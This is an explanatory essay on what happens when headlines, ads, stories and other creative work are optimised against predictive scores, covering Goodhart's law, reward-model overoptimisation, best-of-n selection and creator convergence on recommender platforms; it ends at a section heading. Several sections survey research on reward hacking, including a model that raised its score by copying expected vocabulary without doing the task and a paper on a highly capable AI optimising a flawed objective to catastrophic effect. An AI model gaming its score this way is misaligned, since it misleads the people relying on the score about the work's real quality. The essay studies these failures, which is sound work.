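# What happens to creative work when it is optimised against an automated predictive score

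## What does it mean to optimise creative work against a predictive score?

Predictive models now score a good deal of creative work, often before any audience sees it. The score given to a headline, advertisement, song, video or picture is an estimate of how well it will do or how good it is. Optimising the work against that score means revising it, or choosing among versions of it, to raise the score. Writers and designers do this by hand, and AI systems do it on a much larger scale. Researchers in advertising, recommender systems, economics and machine learning have studied, mostly separately, what happens to the work when its score rises.

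Suppose a copywriter at a news site needs a headline for an article about superheroes and mental illness. The site has a model trained on old headlines and the clicks they received. The copywriter types a draft, and the model predicts that 0.8% of the people shown it will click. A new verb raises the prediction to 0.9%, so the copywriter keeps it, then discards another change that lowers the prediction. After a dozen rounds, the prediction is 1.3% and the site publishes the headline.

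The copywriter is the creator, the model is the scorer, and the predicted percentage is the score. The goal is whatever the site's publisher wants the headline to achieve, such as attracting readers who find the article worth their time and come back. Nothing in the loop measures that goal. The score is a proxy for it, meaning a measure used in its place.

Optimisation pressure is how hard someone pushes to raise the score, and a dozen rounds is mild. Dentsu-ho, a publication of the Japanese advertising agency Dentsu, describes a tool from 2018 that pushed much harder. It combined text, images, layouts and colours into thousands or tens of thousands of banner advertisements, without checking whether the text was the same colour as the background. A second model then predicted each banner's click-through rate, the share of people shown the banner who click on it, and ranked the banners. People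 chose a few from the top of the list, and a designer tidied them up.

Click predictors are one kind of scorer among several:

- A recommender predicts how a user will respond to each item and orders a feed accordingly.
- A search ranker estimates how well a page answers a query and orders the results.
- An advertising response model estimates the chance that someone shown an advertisement will click or buy.
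- A language model used as a judge reads a work and, on instruction, rates it or picks the better of two.
- An image preference model, trained on people's choices between pictures, estimates how much people would like a new one.

A predictive score can combine several predictions. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the social network X bases its feed on predictions of 15 responses to each post, including replies, reposts, blocks and reports, which it weights and combines. A score can also depend on who sees the work. The click model in *Interactor* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for search advertisements, takes the user, the advertisement and its text as inputs, so the same description has a separate score for each possible viewer.

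### Predicted scores and measured results

A predicted score is available before anyone has seen the work, while a measured result, such as the number of clicks a headline drew, is available only afterwards. Between 2013 and 2015, the US news site Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen visitors and logged the clicks, which left an unusually good record for comparing predictions with results. In one test, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" drew clicks from 1.20% of the people who saw it, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" drew clicks from 0.27%.

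Jung and An (2026) tested a range of predictors on 2,892 such pairs in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. A language model with eight billion parameters, asked which headline it would click, picked the winner 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Opus 5.5, a far stronger model from the AI company Anthropic, reached 72.1% as a judge. The eight-billion-parameter model reached 86.5% after further training on click records from earlier tests. Before that training, it chose the losing headline in the Batman pair, as did Opus 5.5.

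Even an accuracy of 86.5% means a wrong choice on about one pair in seven, and these pairs were easier to judge than most. Jung and An took the most clearly separated pair from each test, and a third of the tests had no pair clear enough to use. A copywriter choosing among drafts faces something closer to picking the best of all the headlines in a test, about four on average. The click-trained model did that correctly 46.1% of the time.

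How someone obtains the score also matters. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) had two language models rate headlines from 190 Upworthy tests with a clear winner, once in the roles of ten different readers and once as a generic reader, with thirty ratings per headline each way. The ten-reader panel identified the top headline 39% of the time with one model and 42% with the other, compared with 55% and 62% for the generic reader. A copywriter who switched from one prompt to the other would be optimising against a different score, even though the audience had not changed.

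Some of the errors are systematic. In the real tests, headlines with question marks lost to their rivals more often than they won, but the eight-billion-parameter model tended to pick them when Jung and An only prompted it. A copywriter who revised headlines to suit the model's answers would tend to use more question marks and probably get fewer clicks.

Measured clicks, like predicted scores, are a proxy, and a noisy one. About 1% of viewers clicked on a typical Upworthy headline. At 3,000 viewers, the fewest Maiorano accepted for a headline, that is 30 clicks, and chance alone will commonly move the count by five or six either way. The site's random assignment also had a fault from June 2013 to January 2014. Jung and An dropped those months. When Maiorano did the same, the generic reader still found the top headline more often.

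Readers may dislike click-bait and still click on it, as Jung and An point out. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) tries to distinguish click-bait headlines, which use vague references to hide their meaning, from legitimate ones, which may briefly withhold something provided that the article supplies it and the reader is not misled. The winning Upworthy headline, with its unnamed "this superhero", could be either, depending on the article, but its click rate would be 1.20% in both cases.

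Time spent with a work is arguably closer to what a publisher wants than a click is, but it is harder to predict. On data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, Jung and An trained the same model to tell which of two videos a user had watched for longer than about 18 seconds or to the end. Using only the captions, the model was right 56% of the time. The measure a scorer predicts well may therefore not be the one closest to the publisher's goal, and a team that wants a usable score has a reason to settle for clicks.

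Teams still use predictions because they can't measure how a draft performs without publishing it. Zhang, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *ADTEC*, interviewed people who run search advertising and described the usual cycle: creators write the text, a person or system evaluates it, a platform delivers it, customers respond, and the results go back to the advertiser to inform the next round. Delivering every draft would show customers bad advertisements, so many organisations estimate clicks from past deliveries. These estimates are rough. The best model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Japanese advertisements had a correlation of about 0.5 with a label based on real click rates, so it accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in that label.

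### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The worry that a measure becomes less reliable when used this way is older than any of these systems. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any steady pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control events. He had in mind how the amount of money the public held related to incomes and interest rates. That relation was steady around 1970, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its limits on lending, but within a couple of years it had broken down.

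Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had made a similar point as early as 1969, and Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks he was probably first. Campbell was concerned with how people behave, and argued that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In one of his examples, teaching contractors in Texarkana were paid by their pupils' gains on a test, and they taught the pupils the answers.

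The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities and drew on an earlier phrase of Keith Hoskin's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's "tend to" or Campbell's "the more", because it rules out a score that loses some of its value under pressure but remains useful, which is a real possibility for creative work. It also combines failures with different causes, of which Manheim counts four.

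### Three outcomes that need separate measurements

"The score stopped working" can describe at least three different situations, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The score may rise faster than quality, meaning how well the work serves its goal. The predicted click rate of the copywriter's headline rose from 0.8% to 1.3%. If a randomised test shows that the real rate rose from 0.8% to 0.9%, the headline did improve, but the score overstated the improvement about fivefold. Detecting this requires predicting and measuring the optimised work's performance in the same units. *Interactor* reports part of such a check. On test data from logged advertisements, its click model predicted 1.04 clicks for every real one. To see whether optimisation raises this ratio, researchers would have to compute it again on descriptions written to raise the prediction. Where the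 score has no natural unit, as with a judge's eight out of ten, they can use human ratings or a held-out scorer, which is trained on separate data and not used to guide the work.

Quality may also fall outright, so that the optimised work serves its goal worse than the unoptimised version would have, even if clicks go up. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an advertisement for condominiums that leads to a page about single-family homes, and their benchmark tests for such mismatches separately from predicted clicks. *Beyond Quality* (2025), which concerns machine-written advertising headlines, separately measures whether a headline is faithful and relevant to the advertised content. These measures are automated proxies too. Blind ratings by readers, or a count of who comes back a month later, would get closer to the goal but cost more. Any measure needs a comparison group that worked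 without the score, since quality can drop for other reasons. If the score falls along with quality, the scorer is working as intended.

The last possibility is that diversity falls as the works in a collection grow more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. A hundred headlines might all follow the same formula, even if each is as good as before and its predictions are accurate. This can't be detected from the score of any single work. For example, X's engineers designed its ranking model so that the posts in a batch can't influence one another's predictions. At that step, the tenth near-copy of a joke gets the same predictions as it would have alone.

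Creators are badly placed to notice either. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) studied students who made visual designs with generative AI tools and were graded on following instructions to avoid a generic AI look. Their designs converged, but the students felt that they had not. Each student had a good view of one design but saw very little of the whole collection.

### How researchers measure diversity

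*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) surveys the methods in use, including human ratings, overlap in wording, clustering, and an idea's rarity within a reference population.

One way to measure homogenisation uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a work, such that works the model treats as similar get similar lists. The usual comparison between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A collection of n works has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 headlines make 4,950. A rise in the mean similarity over all the pairs is homogenisation. This measure depends on what the embedding captures. An embedding that mostly registers topic will give two headlines for one article a high similarity, however different their style. Counting shared words instead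 can miss similarities in plot. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites research on machine-written stories that repeated the same plot elements in different words, so a count of shared words would have rated them as diverse.

The other calculation sorts works into styles and asks how many styles the collection effectively has. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each style, the entropy is

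H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and the effective number of styles is exp(H). Take two styles, questions and statements. With a 50/50 split, H is 0.693 and exp(H) is 2.0. With a 90/10 split, H is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, and exp(H) is about 1.38. A plain count gives two styles both times. The effective number registers that the second collection is most of the way to having one.

Neither the effective number of styles nor mean similarity can replace the other. The effective number treats any two styles as equally far apart, so an even split between two barely distinguishable formulas still gives 2.0, while mean similarity would be high. The effective number also depends on how someone defines the styles, so splitting one category into two raises it even if the work hasn't changed.

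Both calculations need a decision about whose work goes into the collection. Variety within one creator's output and variety across creators can move in opposite directions. Imagine four writers who produce equal amounts:

| What the writers do | Effective styles within each writer | Effective styles in the pooled work | Pooled ÷ within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each keeps to a style of their own | 1 | 4 | 4 |
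| All four split their work evenly between the same two styles | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All four use the same single style | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column measures how much the writers differ from one another. It is 1 when they all produce the same mix of work and 4 when four equally productive writers have no kinds of work in common. The top row shows complete specialisation, where each writer makes a different kind of work. From the top row to the second, each writer's work becomes twice as varied but the pooled work becomes half as varied, so measuring only individual portfolios would show a gain in variety.

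An advertiser cares about variety within its own output because, as Zhang and colleagues note, customers tire of seeing the same advertisement and its performance declines. Someone scrolling through a feed sees work pooled from many sources, so variety across the pool matters more to them. Dhingra draws the same distinction for language models, where one model's repeated answers can converge and so can the answers of models trained independently. People who use such a model for ideas can also end up with ideas more like one another's, a similarity that is visible only when their lists are compared.

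## Why can a higher score stop meaning better work?

When work is optimised against a score, the patterns in past data that the scorer relies on can stop holding for different reasons. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted these reasons into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional error mostly wastes effort, while the other three can make the work worse.

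### The four types

In the simplest model of regressional failure, a work's score is its quality plus random noise, so picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for noise. The highest-scoring of fifty headlines is probably good, but the model probably also overrates it. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height goes with skill, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest few.

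Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes work beyond the range where the old pattern holds. Suppose a site's past headlines had at most one emotive word, and those with one drew more clicks. A copywriter who uses five is assuming that the pattern continues beyond the data. The scorer may have had too little data to reveal the true relation, or the relation itself may change at some point, for example when readers start to take the headline for spam.

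Causal failure happens when someone changes a feature that is correlated with success but doesn't cause it. For example, songs with string arrangements might sell well because the labels that can afford strings also spend heavily on promotion. A scorer trained on those songs will rate strings highly, which is useful to a buyer choosing among finished songs from those labels. But a producer who adds synthetic strings to a demo raises its score without getting any of the promotion. The same scorer can therefore help people choose among finished works but be useless for revising them.

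*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports a similar problem outside creative work. In one test, a change to a language model's prompt raised its score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects, which was the task.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. A video platform might rank videos by predicted watch time because viewers used to stay for videos they liked. Creators who want a high rank then promise a revelation in the title and hold it back until the last seconds. Viewers stay, so the prediction is accurate, but watch time no longer indicates that they liked the video. Manheim's example is a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts grading students on how many they ask.

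Manheim and Garrabrant note that the types often occur together. The copywriter with the click predictor could easily run into the first three in one afternoon.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

How much regressional error costs can be worked out exactly if quality and score follow a joint normal distribution. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

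quality = r × score + e

where e averages zero and is independent of the score. Someone who chooses by score alone learns nothing about e, so the chosen work has an expected quality of r times its expected score. With n independent drafts, the expected top score is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For r = 0.7:

| Drafts compared | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Gap |
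| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.57 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The gap between score and quality doubles as the number of drafts increases from 10 to 1,000, but quality rises throughout. This kind of selection error only makes the score rise faster than quality.

The overstatement can look worse in raw units. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the share of a predicted gain that is real when the score equals quality plus independent normal noise. That share is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. It equals r², or 0.49 here, so a predicted gain of one percentage point in click rate would produce a real gain of about half a point.

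A team that knows the share can multiply every predicted gain by 0.49 and get a forecast that is right on average. This removes the overstatement, at least for drafts like the ones used to work out the correction. But no rescaling will find the better draft that a noisy score ranked lower, and in that sense Manheim and Garrabrant are right that regressional error cannot be avoided.

A publisher who checks only its top-scoring work can also mistake a useful score for a useless one. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that in the normal case the correlation between score and quality among works above a threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Expected quality keeps rising, provided that quality varies more than the error does. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A site could find almost no relation between predicted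 and real clicks among its highest-scoring headlines and scrap a scorer that was helping it.

### How optimisation can make work worse

Quality falls when optimisation leads to work that the scorer misjudges. Suppose a headline with x emotive words has a true value of 4x − x². The first word helps a lot, the second helps a little, and each one after that does harm. The scorer was trained only on headlines with no emotive words, worth 0, or one, worth 3. The rule 3x fits those headlines perfectly, but it also raises the score for each word that does harm.

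| Emotive words | Score (3x) | True value (4x − x²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |

A second emotive word raises the score by 3 but the value by only 1, so the score overstates a real improvement. A third lowers the value. A headline with four emotive words has the highest score in the table but is no more valuable than a headline with none.

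Checking the scorer against other old headlines from the same site would reveal no error, because they also contain zero or one emotive word. More headlines of that kind wouldn't help. A held-out scorer trained on separate headlines from the same range would probably miss the problem too, because it would fit the same straight line. To find the error, somebody has to publish headlines with two, three and four emotive words and see what happens.

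In that example the scorer goes wrong gradually. It can also be wrong about one rare kind of work, and then a large enough search will find it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical case, which could describe three headline formulas. In that example the score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious component, and the rare formula C gets full marks on the spurious part:

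| Formula | Share of drafts | Quality | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and quality are strongly correlated across ordinary drafts, at 0.88. In best-of-n, someone generates n drafts and publishes the one with the highest score. A single draft has an average quality of 0.74. With four drafts, the average quality of the published one rises to 0.84, because the scorer rates A above B and C rarely turns up. With fifty, it falls to 0.58, because most batches contain C, which always gets the highest score. From 19 drafts onwards, the site would do better on average to publish its first draft.

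The scorer in the previous section's arithmetic, with a correlation of 0.7 and normal errors, is the weaker of the two by the usual measure, yet no amount of selection with it lowers expected quality. A team therefore can't use overall correlation to judge how much selection is safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same point with a scorer that overrates every work by the same amount. Its scores are wrong but its ranking is right, so best-of-n selection with it does no harm.

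In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that, under fairly general conditions, average quality under best-of-n can follow one of four patterns as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "inevitable" in their summary, but their theorem also allows the other three patterns.

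### Over-optimisation curves

The rise-and-fall curve became famous through an experiment by Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, and later work still borrows its design. They wanted to measure quality at many levels of optimisation pressure, which would have taken more human ratings than they could pay for. Instead, they used a six-billion-parameter reward model (a scorer trained on people's preferences) and treated its ratings as true quality. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

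Then they optimised a language model's answers against the small scorers. One method was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model itself so that its answers score higher. They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of optimised answers has moved from the model's original output. For best-of-n it is

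KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which comes to 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at about the best of 150 and loses the whole gain at about the best of 24 million. If the formula holds, best-of-n takes a long time to undo its gains, although the headline formulas above show that quality can fall much sooner when the scorer has one bad blind spot.

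Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller β, meaning less over-optimisation. More training data also reduced over-optimisation, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the scorers were barely better than guessing. Using a larger language model to write the answers hardly changed the point at which quality peaked.

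"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's types of Goodhart failure. Normally distributed noise can't make quality fall, so the paper attributes the β term mainly to extremal failure, as answers drift away from anything in the scorer's training data, and part of the shortfall in α to regressional error. This explanation is plausible, but the paper didn't test it separately. A larger caveat is that the experiment measured quality by the gold model's scores, so it couldn't detect where that model misjudged what people like. The prompts were also general instructions, not creative briefs.

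*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. It found that the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the divergence, so over-optimisation evidently occurs even without an explicit score.

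What Gao and colleagues lacked was a clean account of training data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons the scorer learned from, and p is the share of possible works that would suit a given brief. Whichever of K and the logarithm is smaller sets the limit. Pushing harder helps until the data run out of information, and collecting more data helps only if somebody then pushes harder.

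They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), and up to 8,192 candidate answers per prompt. For the smallest scorer, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the finding that peak quality rises slowly with more data. Multiplying the data by 500, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. A publisher with a great deal of click data therefore shouldn't expect to be able to optimise much harder against its scorer than a rival with a moderate amount.

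This theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse, because the scorer in the proof is the best possible estimate of quality given the data, and optimising against such a score never lowers expected quality. Real scorers make errors like those in the table of emotive words. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an extremely capable AI that optimises a flawed objective without limit. It gives conditions under which the result is much worse than random behaviour, while limiting the AI's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The paper is about superintelligence, but in its model, as with the 2% headline, the harm comes from how well the system searches.

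### Heavy-tailed error

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that they hardly matter. If the errors have a heavy tail, though, a large search can still find enormous ones, because the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how heavy-tailed errors affect optimisation.

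If a score is the sum of a work's quality and an independent error, a very high score can come from either part or both. When both have light tails, a very high score usually means that both are fairly high, and Kwa and colleagues prove that quality can then rise without limit if it has no ceiling. When the error has a heavy tail and quality doesn't, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error, and the work itself is unremarkable. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the works above it falls back to the average of all works, so optimisation can keep raising the score while leaving the work no better, on average, than if nobody had optimised it.

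Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model can raise its average score very high by producing extremely high-scoring outputs so rarely that the divergence stays small.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish weak Goodhart, where further optimisation is useless for the goal, from strong Goodhart, where it is harmful. They trace the difference to the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error and quality are independent. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend to fall on the worst works, as might happen if a scorer made all its biggest mistakes on keyword-stuffed nonsense. Optimisation then drives quality to its minimum,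 and quality falls faster when the tail is thinner. To judge whether further optimisation would be harmful, a team would therefore need to know which works its scorer gets most wrong, as well as the shape of the tail.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two language reward models and found little sign of them. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal, though its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but the ones they found had only modest scores. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because they observed the spread of scores, not of errors, and they think that errors in practice probably do depend on quality.

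Many creative scores have a ceiling, such as 100% for a predicted click rate or ten for a judge who marks out of ten. A ceiling rules out heavy tails in the strict sense, but the example of the three headline formulas still went wrong at 19 drafts, even though every score in it lies between 0 and 1.

### Agreement with people on ordinary work

Developers usually defend a scorer by showing that it agrees with human judges, and some recent results are good. *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence* (Addis, Attanasi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT on about 30 works by professionals in the creative industries, roughly ten each from a drawing, a mathematical and a verbal task. Four human judges had already rated the works, and ChatGPT rated each one from 1 to 10 in 20 separate runs. Adding its ratings to the panel's didn't reduce agreement, even in its least consistent run.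 Agreement was strongest for drawings and weakest for the verbal task, where people also disagreed most. ChatGPT gave higher marks than the judges, which wouldn't affect the choice among works if the gap were the same for all of them.

Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, in *AI Judges in Design* (2026), set a stricter standard for early design sketches. They gave models that handle text and images nine examples with an expert's ratings, then a new sketch to rate. They compared the models' ratings with the experts' in six ways: agreement, size and direction of error, differences between groups of raters, rank correlation, equivalence within a preset margin, and overlap between the lists of top-rated designs. The best AI judges came close to expert level on uniqueness, creativity and drawing quality, and on a few measures agreed with an expert better than a second expert did. They also did better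 than two-thirds of the trained novices.

Automated judges have done less well with stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human-written stories and 100 written by language models. On the human-written stories, the rank correlation between readers and a language-model judge was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Readers rated the two sets about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5, but the judge gave every AI story a 5. A writer could hardly optimise against that score, since it can't rank candidates that all get the maximum.

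Other studies report similar figures. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.159 between human reviewers and a language-model judge. In *LitBench* (2025), ten language models, used as judges without further training, agreed with people's preferences between stories 58% to 73% of the time.

These figures suggest that the r = 0.7 used earlier is high for fiction. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.7 means ranking about 75% of random pairs correctly, slightly more than the best judge in *LitBench*. A rank correlation of 0.23 corresponds to an r of roughly 0.35. With an r that low, the highest-scoring of 1,000 stories would have an expected quality about 1.1 standard deviations above average. That is still an improvement, assuming normal errors, but a scorer with r = 0.7 would achieve it with around ten stories.

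None of these people made their work to score well with the judge that rated it, which limits what even the good results can establish. Headline formula C, discussed earlier, makes up 2% of drafts. A random sample of 30 works has a 55% chance of containing no example of it, and a sample of ten has an 82% chance. A validation study of that size would probably miss the flaw in the scorer, but a search through a few hundred drafts would almost certainly find a draft that exploits it and select that draft for publication. A larger sample would include a few examples, but they would barely change an average taken over all the works.

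In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy on a standard test predicts the results of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model, the stand-in for true quality, for the other nine. Higher accuracy did tend to go with better results after optimisation, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, which applied more pressure. But reward models with nearly the same accuracy could give quite different results.

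The most informative test pairs depended on the optimisation method. For best-of-n, they set a middling answer against a poor one, while for reinforcement learning they set a good answer against a middling one, presumably because training had moved the output up into that range. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise warns that accuracy may mislead when it is measured on outputs unlike those of the model in training. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sampling test answers from the model they later optimised, but a model's answers before optimisation may be a poor guide to its answers afterwards.

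Language-model judges can fail when text stops looking normal. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared judges before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Asked which of two stories was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that the raw models passed. When the text was scrambled, some kept choosing whichever story was in a particular position. A study that uses only properly written stories would miss this, but an automated search for high scores isn't limited to such stories. The direct way to test whether higher scores still mean better work is to optimise work against the scorer and then measure the results by other means, as researchers have done for advertising text.

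## When should creators converge, and when should they specialise?

Creators' work can become more alike even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose two creators post to the same platform and each must choose style A or style B. A share *a* of the audience likes only A, and everyone else likes only B. Each creator wants their work to reach as many people who like it as possible.

If the platform gives every work a single average score and shows everybody the highest-scoring one, both creators will make A whenever *a* is above one half. A work in style B would always rank below a rival's work in style A, so nobody would see it. With a 60/40 split, 40% of the audience then gets nothing it likes, although the average scores are accurate.

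Now suppose that the platform predicts what each person will like and shows them that. One creator already makes A. If the second creator makes A too, they share A's audience and each gets *a*/2. By making B, the second creator would get the whole of B's audience, 1 − *a*. B is the better choice when

1 − a > a/2, which means a < 2/3

If the audience splits 60/40 between A and B, the second creator reaches 30% of it by making A and 40% by making B, so they make B. If it splits 70/30, they reach 35% by making A and 30% by making B, so both creators make A.

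Personalised recommendations therefore don't guarantee variety. In the 70/30 case, 30% of the audience gets nothing it likes, just as it would under an average score. A publisher that employed both creators would have one of them work in style B, because a second work in style A only takes viewers from the first. Competing creators don't have this reason to choose different styles, unless the platform trains its recommender to encourage variety.

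### The number of creators and what they earn

Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, proved a more general version of the two-thirds rule. No creator gains by switching from style f to style g if

n_f / m_f ≤ (n_g + 1) / m_g

where n is the number of creators making a style and m is the number of people who like it. In other words, f must be no more crowded than g would be with one more creator in it. Ten creators with a 70/30 audience divide seven to three, and each gets 10% of the audience.

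All n creators therefore make A only if *a* is at least n/(n + 1). At 70/30, two creators both make A, but a third would make B, because B brings in 30% of the audience and splitting A's audience three ways would bring in only 23%. With ten creators, one would make B even if only 10% of people liked it.

The rule assumes that people who like B are worth nothing to someone who makes A. That is reasonable if creators earn money only when people engage with their work, but some platforms pay for views. If both creators make A, people who like B still see one of the two works, because the platform has nothing else to show them. Each creator then gets half of all views. Switching to B brings in only 1 − *a*, so both make A whenever *a* exceeds one half. The same arithmetic for larger numbers gives the share of the audience that must prefer A before every creator makes it:

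| Creators | Platform pays for views | Platform pays for engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Paying for engagement helps a minority style to survive, but it makes little difference once there are many creators.

### Randomness in recommendations

Competition for views resembles the economist Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, in which two sellers choose where to stand along a line and both end up in the middle. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of competition to modern recommenders and calls it an exposure game. Each person and each work is represented by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The score is the inner product of the two embeddings, which is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Creators choose what kind of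 work to make but can't change its quality, and production costs nothing. The scorer and the audience stay fixed while the creators adapt.

A person sees a given work with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is called the temperature. At a temperature of zero, everyone sees only their top-scoring work. As the temperature rises, lower-scoring works are shown more often, until every work has nearly the same chance of being seen. Platforms add randomness like this partly to learn what people think of works they would not otherwise see.

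Hron and colleagues proved that a high enough temperature can discourage niche work. If all creators then make work that matches the audience's average taste, none of them can gain more than a tiny amount by changing. At low temperatures, creators settle near particular groups and place themselves between those groups and the nearest rival.

The two-style example shows why. Suppose creators earn from engagement, the audience is split 60/40, and people who like B see the B work only 75% of the time. Making B brings in 0.75 × 40% = 30% of the audience, the same as the second creator would get by making A. With any more randomness, both creators make A. A niche creator depends on reaching the few people who want the work, and randomness means some of them are shown something else.

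Hron and colleagues also simulated 10 or 100 creators, using user embeddings from film ratings (MovieLens) and music listening records (LastFM). The creators' works clustered at a temperature of 1 and were more spread out at 0.1 and 0.01. But at very high temperatures, what a creator makes hardly affects exposure, so creators lose little by making work that is far from the average.

Acharya and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when creators earned from engagement. In their MovieLens simulations, all creators made the same kind of work at a temperature of 100, some began to specialise at around 10, and they specialised most at 0.01. Creators' total earnings and the benefit to users both fell as the temperature rose. These are a single finding, because the model uses the same engagement to measure both.

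A system with little randomness may never settle, though. When each person saw only the top-scoring work, the simulated creators reached a stable arrangement in 269 of 360 runs. They did so in all 360 at temperatures of 0.1 and above. In the remaining 91 runs, the search ended with at least one creator still able to gain by switching.

The two models also differ in what creators converge on. In an exposure game, they converge on a blend that matches the average taste. Acharya and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, each creator in their model concentrates on a single feature, so at high temperatures they all choose the most popular one. A better match makes a work more likely to reach someone and more engaging once it does, so earnings rise faster than the match. Under one of their rules for allocating exposure, a creator whose work has match x with a person, while rivals'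 works have a total match of 1, earns x²/(x + 1), so a full match earns 0.5 and a half match earns 0.17. A work split evenly between two people with opposite tastes would earn 0.33 in total, less than the 0.5 from pleasing one fully.

### The cost of pleasing everyone

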